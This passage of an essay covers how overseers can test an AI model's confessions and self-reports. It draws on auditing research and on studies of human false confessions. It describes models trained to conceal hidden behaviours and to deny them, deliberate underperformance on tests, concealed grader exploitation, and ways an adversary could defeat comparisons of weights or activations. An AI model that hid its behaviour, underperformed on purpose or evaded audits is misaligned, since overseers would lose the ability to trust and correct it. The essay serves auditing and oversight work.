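A fine-tuned model has no record of its earlier weights either. At best, it can describe how it tends to behave now. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models could sometimes do this for habits learned in fine-tuning, without being trained to describe themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of that study's tests on open-weight models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

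In three tests, researchers trained a model to prefer risky gambles to safe ones, to write insecure code, or to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a particular word. Even with very small changes to a single layer, the models' answers about themselves matched the new habit 100% of the time for gambles, 85% for code, and 66% or 56% for the word game, depending on the word.

These figures need a false-alarm rate. Bozoukov and colleagues provide a rough substitute, because they also asked models about a habit they had not been pushed towards. Models pushed towards risky gambles gave answers that counted as admitting insecure code about 20% of the time, and models pushed towards insecure code gave answers that counted as admitting a taste for risk about 11% of the time. On those figures, an admission of insecure code is roughly 4 times as likely from a model with that habit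 as from one without it, and an admission of a taste for risk is roughly 9 times as likely.

The questions contained strong hints, however. In one, the model was told that somebody had fine-tuned its choices between lotteries and was asked in which direction. In another, it was asked whether it wrote secure or insecure code. An overseer who doesn't know what an adversary has changed wouldn't know which specific question to ask, and trying thousands of them would produce false alarms.

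The models may also have described their own behaviour correctly without examining it. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the correct reports by adding one fixed pattern to the activations. A pattern that makes a model choose risky options might also make it more likely to write the word "risk" about itself. Its reports would still match its behaviour, which is useful to an overseer, but only until somebody trained the model to change one without the other.

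### When the trainer also trains the denial

For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They trained the behaviour into some versions with example conversations and into others with 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. At this stage, many of the versions readily disclosed the behaviour when asked.

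The researchers then built an automated questioner to extract as many confessions as it could. Another model rewrote the successful confessions to remove anything revealing, and the researchers trained the 56 versions to give the rewritten answers. For half of the versions, they used a harsher method that also penalised the original confessions. On 50 new prompts and prefills, the models confessed far less often than before, especially after the harsher training, but they still had the hidden behaviours.

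Rewording a question may not be enough to get an overseer past a trained denial. In *AuditBench*, the models' denials held up fairly well on prompts that they had not seen in training, although models trained on documents confessed more often than those trained on conversations. Nguyen and colleagues' training did not carry over from one question to another, which might suggest that rewording could sometimes work. An adversary who trained against only a handful of questions would probably leave more gaps, but the overseer cannot know how thorough the adversary was.

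A high confession rate among models whose trainers added a habit without trying to hide it can badly mislead an overseer who may face an adversary. Suppose 85% of these models admit the habit, and 10% of clean models admit it falsely. A denial would then cut an overseer's suspicion that a model has the habit from 10% to under 2%, and an overseer who relied on these rates would clear the model. But if an adversary has trained altered models to deny the habit, so that only 2% admit it, the same denial would leave the suspicion at about 11%. If the overseer thinks there is an even chance that an adversary trained the denial, the suspicion falls only to about 6.5%.

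### Training the model to report again

An overseer with access to the suspect weights can try to undo the denial with more training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave several hundred copies of a model known habits, then trained a single add-on (a small set of extra weights) that made each copy describe its own habit. They attached the add-on to models not used in this training. For 50 of the 56 *AuditBench* models, it produced a correct description at least once.

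The add-on also partly worked on a model trained to exploit flaws in an automated grading system and to conceal this. It raised the number of planted behaviours the model admitted from 2 to 16, out of 52. But the model never stated the aim behind them, which was to get high scores from the grader, so an overseer would still have had to work out what the behaviours were for.

Shenoy and colleagues warn that the add-on has a high false-positive rate. When they attached it to the original model, many of the habits it reported were false and came from the add-on's own training. They also tested it on two models that a red team had trained to hide their abilities. It described some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from these models, compared with 15.8% from comparable models without that habit. Such a report is only about twice as likely from a model that hides its abilities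 as from one that doesn't, so an overseer should test it rather than treat it as a confession.

Fine-tuning can also have unintended side effects, which an adversary may not think to train a model to deny. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They measured how each one's responses to 1,523 safety prompts differed from those of the model it was based on. They then trained add-ons to make the models report whether they had become safer or riskier in areas such as violence and hacking. The add-ons worked to some extent on new models and new areas. These were ordinary public models, so the results don't show that the method would work on a model that an adversary had trained to mislead.

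Both methods also depend on starting from a clean model. Shenoy and colleagues tested this using two hidden behaviours that the models never admitted under direct questioning. When they planted the behaviour after training the add-on, the models reported it in 22% and 26% of responses. When they trained the add-on on a model that already had the behaviour, the figures fell to 8% and 10%. An overseer should therefore train the add-on on a trusted copy of the model rather than the version now running on the developer's servers.

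## Questioning a model without supplying the answer

An overseer who can't retrain a suspect model has to rely on questioning it, and a badly designed interview can produce a false confession. Police have the same problem with human suspects. Psychologists have studied it for decades, and an overseer can adapt much of their advice.

### Three types of false confession

Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a review of the research, sort false confessions into three types.

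Voluntary false confessions come without any pressure from the police. After the 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son, 200 people volunteered confessions. Some people who confess this way want fame or punishment, and many are protecting the real culprit.

In a compliant false confession, suspects know they are innocent but give in to escape the questioning or get something they want, such as sleep or a phone call. After long interrogations, five teenagers confessed to the 1989 attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park, then immediately retracted their confessions. Juries convicted them anyway, and it took 13 years to clear them.

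In an internalised false confession, an innocent suspect comes to believe they committed the crime. Peter Reilly, aged 18, found his mother beaten to death in 1973. After hours of questioning, in which police told him he had failed an infallible lie-detector test, he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He later described a vivid false memory of slashing her throat.

A model that invents a failed safety test when nobody has pushed it to is the closest AI equivalent of a person who makes a voluntary false confession. A model that follows instructions to confess in a hostile system prompt is like a compliant suspect, and one that an adversary has fine-tuned to confess is like Reilly. If these comparisons hold, an overseer can tell the three cases apart by asking the same weights an open question in 100 new conversations with no other instructions. A confession caused by a system prompt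 should disappear, one caused by fine-tuning should keep appearing in similar words, and an invented one should appear occasionally with different details.

The comparison with compliant suspects holds only while the pressure lasts. A suspect can tell the truth afterwards, but a model normally has no record of the March tests, so it still can't report what happened once the hostile instructions are removed. Motives are also less helpful. Police can ask what someone who volunteers a confession hopes to gain, whereas a model that invents a failed test may just be writing a plausible continuation. None of the three types covers a hoaxer who writes the text themselves, which is more like forging a suspect's signature.

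Fine-tuning may also make a model confess to something it doesn't believe. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that a model trained to claim the sky is green might come to believe it, or might only have learned to give that answer. They trained one model to treat its user as female but to deny knowing the user's gender. When they asked it to translate a sentence into French, it used feminine word endings, so the belief affected its work even though it denied having it. An overseer could similarly ask a model to draft a history of its own development, without mentioning March in the request. If the accusation appears only in reply to direct questions, the adversary has probably just trained the model to give a stock answer.

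An adversary might be able to make a model act as if it had something to hide by training it on guilty-sounding reactions, without including the accusation in the training examples. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares "capable" and "incapable" versions of the same models. The incapable versions leaned further towards answering "I don't know" in all five training runs, which covered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

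A model can also give a sincere-sounding false account without any fine-tuning. In a 1996 experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, researchers accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, which none of them had pressed. When a second person falsely claimed to have seen them do it, the share who signed a confession rose from 48% to 94%, and some came to believe they were to blame. A forged log pasted into a conversation could mislead a model in much the same way. The models in Cetoli's experiment invented reasons for words that software had inserted into their answers, even though nobody had changed their weights.

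### Why nobody knows the rate of false confessions

Kassin and colleagues cite two American figures that people often misread. The Innocence Project, which uses DNA tests to re-examine convictions, found that false confessions contributed to nearly 30% of DNA exonerations, including cases where a co-defendant's confession implicated the exonerated person. In the National Registry of Exonerations, which covers more than 3,600 exonerations of all kinds since 1989, 13% of those exonerated had themselves confessed.

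Both figures are shares of exonerations, but someone judging a confession wants to know what share of confessions are false. Suppose courts convict 10,000 people, and 5,000 of them confessed, including 13% of those who are innocent. If 100 of the people convicted are innocent, 13 of the confessions are false, or 0.26%. If 1,000 are innocent, 130 are false, or 2.6%.

Exonerations are also an unusual sample of wrongful convictions. In homicide cases the two figures rise to 61% and 23%, so they depend on which crimes get re-examined. The databases leave out people whose innocence came to light before trial, people who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, and prisoners whose cases nobody has reopened.

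A collection of debunked AI confessions would have the same defects. An overseer needs to know how often clean models confess falsely and can find out by questioning models known to be clean.

### What pressure does to a confession

The Reid technique, the most influential method in American police training, starts with an interview in which the investigator tries to judge whether the suspect is lying. If the investigator decides they are, an interrogation follows. The interrogator first tells the suspect that they are guilty, then rejects denials and suggests excuses that make the crime sound forgivable. In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) tested how excuses and offers affect guilty and innocent people.

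Each student in the experiment solved some logic problems with a partner, who was secretly working for the researchers, and had to solve others alone. In half the groups, the partner asked for help with one of the problems meant to be solved alone, and the researchers kept only the students who broke the rule by helping. In the other groups, the partner never asked, so those students were innocent. An experimenter who didn't know which students were guilty then accused each student of sharing answers and asked for a signed confession.

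Some students heard sympathetic excuses, a tactic called minimisation. Others were offered a deal in which they could sign and come back for an extra session, or refuse and face an annoyed professor. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. The last column gives the ratio of true to false confessions, used here as a likelihood ratio.

| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Ratio | Belief in guilt after a confession, starting from 50% |
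|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.67 | 88% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 | 84% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.50 | 82% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 | 67% |

With both tactics, the experimenter got nearly twice as many true confessions and about seven times as many false ones. Refusing to confess became better evidence of innocence, because innocent students were 4.4 times as likely as guilty ones to refuse, up from 1.7 times without the tactics. Someone who applies a lot of pressure should therefore put more weight on a denial and less on a confession.

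The ratio of 7.67 is unreliable. The 296 students were split into eight groups of about 37, so the 6% represents about two people. One more false confession in that group would have cut the ratio to about 5.7. The finding that each tactic raises confessions is much better supported, because it is based on all the students. Minimisation raised the overall confession rate from 34.5% to 57.4%, and the deal raised it from 37.8% to 54.1%.

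Police trainers object to this kind of evidence. Welner and DeLisi (2025) argue in *False Confessions*, a review the Reid company features on its website, that students in staged exercises bear no resemblance to suspects facing real interrogators. A murder suspect risks decades in prison, while a student accused of cheating risks an awkward conversation. In their view, people confess mainly because they think there is proof against them, and less because of pressure.

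Russano and colleagues accept that confession rates would probably be lower in real cases, but think the same psychological processes are at work. Kassin and colleagues answer more broadly that the field also draws on proven cases, recorded interrogations, archives and surveys. In one set of 125 proven false confessions, the interrogations with known lengths averaged 16.3 hours, while American and Canadian investigators estimated that a typical one lasts 1.6 hours. This comparison is also imperfect, since innocent suspects may be questioned for longer because they hold out longer.

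The objection is a good reason not to apply the students' percentages to anyone else, including models. It does less to weaken the conclusion that pressure leads innocent people to confess, which real cases also support. An overseer has an advantage over a psychologist because they can run the experiment on a trusted copy of the actual model. But realism is still a problem if the model recognises the experiment as a test.

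Models respond strongly to an interviewer's manner. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy patients and gave them a standard anxiety questionnaire one question at a time. Scores that would indicate moderate or severe anxiety in a person appeared in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist, 96% with a therapist who used the style of cognitive therapy, and none with a neutral therapist or one who kept firm boundaries.

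The questions were the same each time, so the scores are poor evidence of any lasting state in the models. A warm interviewer doesn't always draw out more, since in another of the experiments warmth led Gemini to tell fewer stories about its training as an injury. Some models also seemed to notice the test. ChatGPT scored 12 and 7 out of 21 in two settings when it was asked the anxiety questions separately, but zero in both when it saw the whole questionnaire at once.

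### How details get into a false confession

A confession seems more believable when it contains details that only the culprit should know. In *The Substance of False Confessions*, Garrett (2010) examined 40 Americans who had confessed to rapes or murders but were later cleared by DNA tests. Trial or pretrial records survived for 38 of them, and in 36 of those cases police reported that the suspect had given specific details of the crime. In 27, detectives stressed that the details were secret or matched other evidence. One of the two exceptions, Freddie Peacock, had a mental disability and could only say, "I did it, I did it."

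The suspects had not been at the crime scenes, so they most likely learned the details from the police. This passing of facts from questioner to speaker is called contamination. Police can do it without meaning to, by asking leading questions or showing photographs.

Jeffrey Deskovic was a teenager when police questioned him for hours about the murder of a classmate. He reportedly drew an accurate diagram of three crime scenes that police had never made public, and said he had hit her with a Gatorade bottle. Police testified that they searched again the next day and found a Gatorade cap. DNA tests had excluded him before the trial, but the prosecutor told the jury that nobody had fed him the facts, and the jury convicted him. He served more than 15 years. New tests in 2006 matched another man, who then confessed. The district attorney's office later concluded that police had either told Deskovic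 the details or spread them around his school by questioning other people.

Garrett's figures don't show how often false confessions are detailed, because the sample came from convictions. Juries are more likely to believe a detailed confession, so vague ones may seldom lead to conviction. But even if every true confession contained details, 36 of the 38 false ones in the sample did too, so the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.06. Detail is good evidence only when the speaker could not have guessed it or learned it from anyone but the culprit.

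A model has more ways than a suspect to pick up details. If the overseer reads the forum post to it, the model learns that a safety test took place in March, that the result was a failure and that the company knew. A system prompt the overseer hasn't seen can contain the same facts. A model with web access can find the post itself and repeat it as if from memory. A company report in its context can provide genuine test names. The model can also build on anything it said earlier in the conversation.

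Merely mentioning an answer may be enough to make a model repeat it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, tests mention and endorsement separately. Some prompts only note that a particular letter is among the answer choices, while others say that a stranger or a professor gave that letter as the answer. An overseer can adapt this design by asking a trusted copy about its safety tests, first without mentioning March, then mentioning it in passing, then claiming that an engineer has confirmed the failure. If the accusation appears only in the last two versions, the model is getting it from the questioner.

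### Planning the interview

Police in England and Wales moved away from accusatory questioning in the 1990s, after a series of wrongful convictions. The method they adopted, PEACE, stands for preparation and planning, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluate. Interviewers use it to get accurate information, whether or not that includes a confession. They ask for an account and test it against what the police already know.

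To prepare for questioning a model, the overseer first lists every checkable detail in the accusation and who knows it. The overseer then withholds some of those details from the model, and also from the interviewer so the interviewer can't leak them. If another model conducts the interviews, the overseer can leave the withheld details out of its instructions.

The interviewer should also not know whether they are talking to the suspect model or the trusted copy. In an experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, interrogators who expected their suspect to be guilty asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder, which made the suspects sound defensive. Observers who heard the recordings then judged these suspects guilty, even when they were innocent. An overseer who already suspects tampering could easily do the same to a model.

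### A leading interview and a neutral one

This table shows two ways of asking about the forum post.

| Stage | Leading version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Why did your developer hide the safety test you failed in March?" | "What do you know about how your developer tested you? It's fine to say you don't know." |
| Detail | "Was it the deception test?" | "Which tests can you name, if any, and what were the results?" |
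| Source | "You remember failing it, don't you?" | "For each thing you've told me, how do you know it?" |
| Challenge | "Are you sure? Our logs say otherwise." | "Would you correct or add anything?" |

Suppose the model answers the leading version of the question by agreeing that it failed a deception test in March and that managers hid the result to protect the launch. The interviewer had already supplied every detail except the motive, which anyone could have guessed.

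Suppose the company's records show one failed test in March, on handling medical files, and only the investigators know this. In the neutral version, the model names that test without help. If there were 12 possible tests and each was an equally likely guess, the answer would multiply the odds that the model had inside information by up to 12. But some guesses are more common than others. If a trusted copy names the medical test 40% of the time when asked to guess, the same answer multiplies the odds by at most 2.5.

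A correct and surprising answer would suggest that someone with access to the records had put the details into the model's training or context. The overseer would then be dealing with a leak or a theft, and should take the rest of the accusation more seriously than if it came from a hoaxer who knew nothing about the test. The answer still would not show that the model remembers the test.

The neutral challenge should follow every answer, including denials. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) notes that an empty prompt such as "Are you sure?" often leads a model to change its answer, so if the interviewer challenges only denials, the final answers will contain too many confessions. Interviewers should never bluff about logs, because a bluff can produce a false confession, as an invented witness can in a police interview.

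### New conversations and different wordings

Asking each question in a new conversation keeps a model from building a story on an early mistake. Khadangi and colleagues counted themes such as punishment, shame and fear of replacement in models' accounts of their training. The number of themes per answer rose over the session when the models could see their earlier answers, and fell when each question came in a new conversation. But the first answers contained 2.33 themes on average in both cases, so a new conversation doesn't remove themes that come from the model's training or the opening question.

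Correcting a model partway through is a poor substitute for starting again. In the same study, firmly telling the models that their emotional accounts were wrong and giving them a technical description instead did not detectably reduce the themes. The correction mentioned punishment and training, which may have led the models to keep bringing them up.

An overseer should vary the wording of each question and the order of any options. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites research in which both affected models' answers. It also cites research in which models gave more socially desirable answers when they could infer that someone was assessing them. The effect of wording was extreme in the Qwen models, which denied all tampering under one wording but gave more varied answers under another.

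Rephrasing a question can give false reassurance if nothing else about it changes. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes asking the model to choose between pairs of outcomes, repeating each choice 30 times with different wordings and orders. The model disagreed with its own majority answer only 8% of the time. But when the question was introduced as coming from Anthropic's model welfare team, the model chose an improvement in its own circumstances over a small benefit to a user 83% of the time, compared with 59% without that introduction.

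The overseer should also vary who seems to be asking and what they seem to want. Anthropic held about 50 interviews on each of 17 topics, varied the interviewers' styles and personas, and reported only the opinions that appeared in most of the interviews. It also used interviewers who pushed in opposite directions, which shows how much an interviewer can change the answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that framing alone could shift the self-reports of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and warns against relying on such reports until someone has tested them for this effect.

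Pressing a model for a definite answer can also lead it to give one it would not otherwise have given. Eleos AI Research, which interviewed two earlier versions of Mythos Preview for Anthropic, found that the model said it was uncertain when asked if it was conscious, but usually gave a qualified yes if the interviewer pressed. Someone who saw only the last answer would get the wrong impression.

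Indirect questions may work slightly better than direct ones. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct descriptions of how they would behave understated harmful behaviour and had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Asking which of two situations would be more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. That is still weak, so an overseer should use the answers only to choose what to test.

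### Questions with known answers

Henry Lee Lucas confessed to hundreds of unsolved murders in Texas in the 1980s. A detective could have exposed him by asking about a murder that never happened. An overseer can check a model the same way, by mixing questions about safety tests that never existed with questions whose true answer is yes.

Cooney and colleagues show why this is necessary. They questioned the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and a version that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Both said yes when asked if they had a "hidden objective" and no when asked if they had a "secret objective". The altered version also falsely said it had a secret objective to take over the world. An overseer who asked only the first question, and only of the altered version, would have thought the interview had worked.

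Cooney and colleagues also asked clean models 40 questions about each of four habits that the models had never learned. Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted the habit in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, and Qwen3.6-27B did so in 2.5%. Even if an altered Llama always admitted its habit, an admission would multiply the odds that the model had been altered by at most about 5 or 6. For Qwen the limit would be about 40, but that figure is based on one false admission per habit.

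These control questions catch a model that will confess to anything, but not one that an adversary has trained to make a single false accusation. Such a model can correctly deny every invented test and still confess to failing one in March, so the overseer also needs to ask a trusted copy the same questions. If the suspect model accuses the company in 35 of 50 new conversations and the trusted copy does so in 1 of 50, the accusation probably comes from altered weights or hidden instructions. If each does so in about 10 of 50, the model is probably repeating something it learned before the suspected interference.

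### Recording the whole interview

During one session with Jeffrey Deskovic, police turned a tape recorder on and off and captured only 35 minutes. Nobody could later tell from the tape who had first mentioned each detail. Kassin and colleagues recommend recording every interrogation from start to finish, and about 30 US states now require this for at least some crimes. Welner and DeLisi, who disagree with much of this research, also favour video recording because it can reveal contamination.

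A recording of an interview with a model should include the system prompt, the settings, every question and answer, and any documents or search results the model could read. It should also include the interviewer's abandoned attempts. An overseer who tries 40 questions and records only the one that produced a confession is selecting evidence in the same way as a thief who picks one answer out of thousands.

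If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the overseer should keep that too. Cooney and colleagues tested four ways of detecting lies in models trained to hide something. A judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other three methods, which used activations or the probabilities of answers, scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The judge had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models that reasoned openly about what they were hiding. A more careful adversary could train a model not to do this.

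A full record lets someone who took no part in the interview trace each detail to where it first appeared. If the interviewer mentions March in the second question and the model mentions it in the third answer, the model's mention of the month has no value as evidence. If the model is the first to name the medical test, the investigators should find out how it got the name.

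## Corroborating the statement and deciding what to do

Even a good interview produces only more statements from the model. American courts have a similar problem with confessions, and they generally won't convict on an out-of-court confession alone. In the Supreme Court's *Opper v. United States* (1954), Justice Reed listed things that can distort a confession, including overzealous investigators, a malicious enemy, and the suspect's weakness under suspicion.

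### What courts require beyond a confession

Under the corpus delicti rule (Latin for "body of the crime"), prosecutors need independent evidence that somebody committed the crime. This protects people who confess to imaginary crimes, but not innocent people who confess to real ones. It didn't protect Jeffrey Deskovic, for example, because nobody doubted that someone had murdered his classmate. The rule can also block a true confession to a crime that left no trace. A theft of model weights could easily leave none, since the original files stay where they were.

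Opper was a Chicago subcontractor who supplied goggles for Air Force survival kits. The Air Force rejected them in January 1951, then reversed its decision after an employee named Hollifield argued for them. Opper told the FBI that he had given Hollifield $1,000 on 14 April, but said it was a loan. Prosecutors had records of a call from Hollifield's home to Opper on 13 April, a $1,000 cheque that Opper dated the same day, and an air ticket in Hollifield's name to Chicago and back on the 14th.

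Federal courts disagreed about how much evidence of this kind they needed. Some wanted independent evidence for every element of the crime. The Supreme Court chose a looser test, now called the trustworthiness rule, which requires substantial independent evidence that would "tend to establish the trustworthiness of the statement". The call, the cheque and the ticket were enough to support Opper's account of the payment. They did not show that Hollifield had done anything for the money, so prosecutors had to prove that entirely from other evidence.

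An overseer should also corroborate each claim separately. A failed test in the company's March records supports "I failed my developer's safety tests in March", but not "The company knew and released me anyway."

The Court also required corroboration for statements in the suspect's favour. This is a good rule for a model's assurance that nobody has altered it. The Court had earlier exempted admissions made before the crime from the corroboration requirement. Similarly, an overseer can trust a model's answers more if it gave them before the suspected interference and the logs of those answers are secure.

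The trustworthiness rule requires evidence independent of the confession, but it can fail when a questioner has fed facts to the suspect. The Gatorade cap that police said they found in the grass after Deskovic's confession appeared to be independent evidence and seemed to confirm what he said, but contamination could explain the match.

### Evidence the adversary could not have supplied

Suppose a model says that someone copied its weights on the night of 3 May, and investigators find a log entry for a large transfer that night. They might have an 80% chance of finding such an entry if the claim is true. If it is false, they might still have a 2% chance, because companies also move large files for innocent reasons. The entry then has a likelihood ratio of 40.

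An adversary could arrange the same match, either by reading the logs and building a story around an innocent transfer, or by adding a false entry. Let q be the chance that an adversary did one of these things if the claim is false. If investigators are as likely to find an arranged match as a real one,

likelihood ratio = 0.8 / [0.8q + 0.02(1 − q)]

The ratio falls from 40 to about 8 if q is 10%, to 2 if q is 50%, and to 1 if q is 100%. Corroboration therefore counts only to the extent that the adversary could not have supplied it. For each piece of evidence, the overseer should ask who could have known about it before the statement appeared, and who could have placed it where it was found.

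By this test, routine evidence from places the adversary never controlled counts for more. A network provider's record of traffic on 3 May is stronger evidence than an entry on a server that the intruder administered. A leaked memo that arrives with the accusation is very weak evidence until someone finds the original.

### Access logs and training data

Stealing weights means moving a very large file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte. A thief who sent it out at one megabyte per second to avoid attention would need more than 11 days, so investigators should check total outbound traffic over weeks as well as look for sudden spikes. An intruder with administrator rights can delete log entries, so a developer should send its logs to a separate system where nobody can change them.

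Training data can explain why a model makes an accusation. If the developer's own data includes a hundred web pages alleging that the company hides failed tests, the model may be repeating them. A developer that sells fine-tuning can also search the examples its customers uploaded, but it won't have the data a thief used to retrain a stolen copy.

Hostile customers can fine-tune a model on examples that each look harmless. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent to catch them. It could read the training data, question both the original and fine-tuned models, and run safety tests before giving a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran the agent 20 times on each of eight hostile and five harmless fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT models.

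With all its tools, the agent flagged the model in 56.2% of audits of hostile models and 1% of audits of harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, it flagged hostile models in 23.1% of audits when it could only read the training data, and in 1.4% when it could only question the models. In one attack, the customer had taught the model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The agent learned the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask a harmful question. An interviewer who hadn't seen the training data would have had no reason to try the cipher. The original model gave a confused reply, and the altered one answered the question.

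At these rates, a flag multiplies the odds of a hostile fine-tune by about 56, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 86%. The absence of a flag would lower it only to about 5%. The figure of 56 is fragile because the 1% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. A second false alarm would have halved the figure. Egler and colleagues also found that extra tools sometimes made the agent worse. When they allowed no false alarms, the agent caught only 6.2% of hostile fine-tunes with the full set of tools, but 45.3% with a simpler set. When another agent reviewed ten separate audits, it caught 49.4% with no false alarms, even though the auditors could only read the data and question the models.

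All of these attacks were meant to make a model help with harmful requests or behave badly, so an overseer looking for an accusation that was trained into a model would have to measure the agent's error rates again.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Investigators can learn more from questioning a model when they can also examine its internals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases in an automated grading system and to conceal that aim. Three of four teams of researchers found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model much as an ordinary customer could, did not find it.

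Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent, which succeeded 13% of the time working alone and 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs. Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and methods for reading the model's internal features, so an outsider without access to either would probably do much worse.

The 56 *AuditBench* models had been trained to deny their hidden behaviours. The investigating agent found these behaviours 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues raised this to 58.0% by giving the agent a tool that started many varied texts and let the model continue them outside the usual chat format. Tools for reading or changing activations generally did less well. One tool meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%.

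The add-on that Shenoy and colleagues trained to make models describe their habits reached 59% with the same kind of agent, barely more than the best text-continuation tool. Unlike the fine-tuning auditor, it can work without the adversary's training data. On nine models that customers could have taught to answer harmful requests in cipher, the add-on helped identify the loss of safeguards 57.8% of the time, though it never mentioned the cipher.

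These success rates make the agents look better than they are. In the *AuditBench* tests, an agent could make ten guesses about each model, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. Every model was also hiding something, so the tests did not measure how often an auditor would accuse an innocent model, which an overseer needs to know.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a contest in which one team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a team of auditors tried to work out which ones. The other three models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had wrongly flagged all three of these models and missed one of the two that underperformed.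 With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

Retraining on a single correct example always restored full performance in the models that had been holding back. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues could therefore fix the problem more reliably than they could detect it, and the same may be true for an overseer with a suspect model.

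### Comparing the suspect with a trusted copy

A hash shows whether the suspect model's weights differ from those of a trusted copy. If they do, the overseer needs to find out what changed. Several recent methods are meant to make this possible even when the overseer doesn't know what the adversary trained the model to do.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) runs a model on ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning. The method lists the words and word fragments whose scores the fine-tuning raised most at each position, then counts which appear most often across the lists. A model trained on false facts about baking gives "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. On a model with many planted biases, the method found words related to more than a third of them. If somebody had trained a model to accuse its developer, the scores of words like "concealed" and "regulators"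 might rise in the same way.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's over the first few words of random text. An AI investigator that saw the results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, and an adversary could easily do this.

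In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (November 2026) tested several kinds of comparison on the same set of models, each with a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switched on. The best method subtracted one set of weights from the other and translated the main differences into words. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour.

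An adversary could still evade any one of the methods. Training the altered model to match the original on ordinary text hid the behaviour from comparisons of outputs and activations, but comparing the weights still revealed it. Rearranging the model's internal units defeated only the comparison of weights. An overseer should therefore use more than one method.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections appeared in the controls too, so an overseer who finds a suspicious difference should run the same check on a harmless fine-tune before drawing conclusions. The researchers also knew which word to look for, whereas an overseer would have to pick it out of long lists.

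*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), from the same month, describes another method that worked on all seven *AuditBench* models tested. The researchers had first screened 13 models and dropped the six that did not show their hidden behaviour clearly enough, so the result gives little evidence about how well the method works on subtle alterations.

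An overseer who can only collect answers from the two models can still have a language model describe how their behaviour differs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that this worked about as well as a method that reads internal features.

| Source of evidence | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|
| Access logs and test records | Cooperation from whoever holds them, but no access to the model |
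| Interviews by a person or an AI agent | A way to question the suspect model |
| Comparison of answers | A way to question the suspect model and a trusted copy |
| Egler and colleagues' auditing agent | The training data, and a way to question the model from before and after fine-tuning |
| Diff Mining | Both models' scores for possible next words |
| Comparison of activations or weights | Both sets of weights |
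| Shenoy and colleagues' add-on | The suspect's weights and a clean copy for training the add-on |

An overseer who has only a forum post can't use methods that examine the suspect model. They can still test a trusted copy, but that won't show what an altered copy would do. Their best chance of checking the statement is through logs and test records.

### How much proof an action needs

Evidence rarely settles the matter, so the overseer has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Let C be the cost of acting on it if it is false, and L the loss from doing nothing if it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

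p > C / (C + L)

If a needless investigation costs 1 and a missed theft costs 50, the threshold for investigating is a 1/51 probability of theft, or about 2%. This assumes that an investigation would prevent the whole loss. If it would catch only half of all thefts, the expected saving from investigating a real theft would be 25, and the threshold would rise to 1/26, or about 4%.

The next table uses invented costs to show how much the threshold depends on the action.

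| Action | Claim that has to be true | C | L | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
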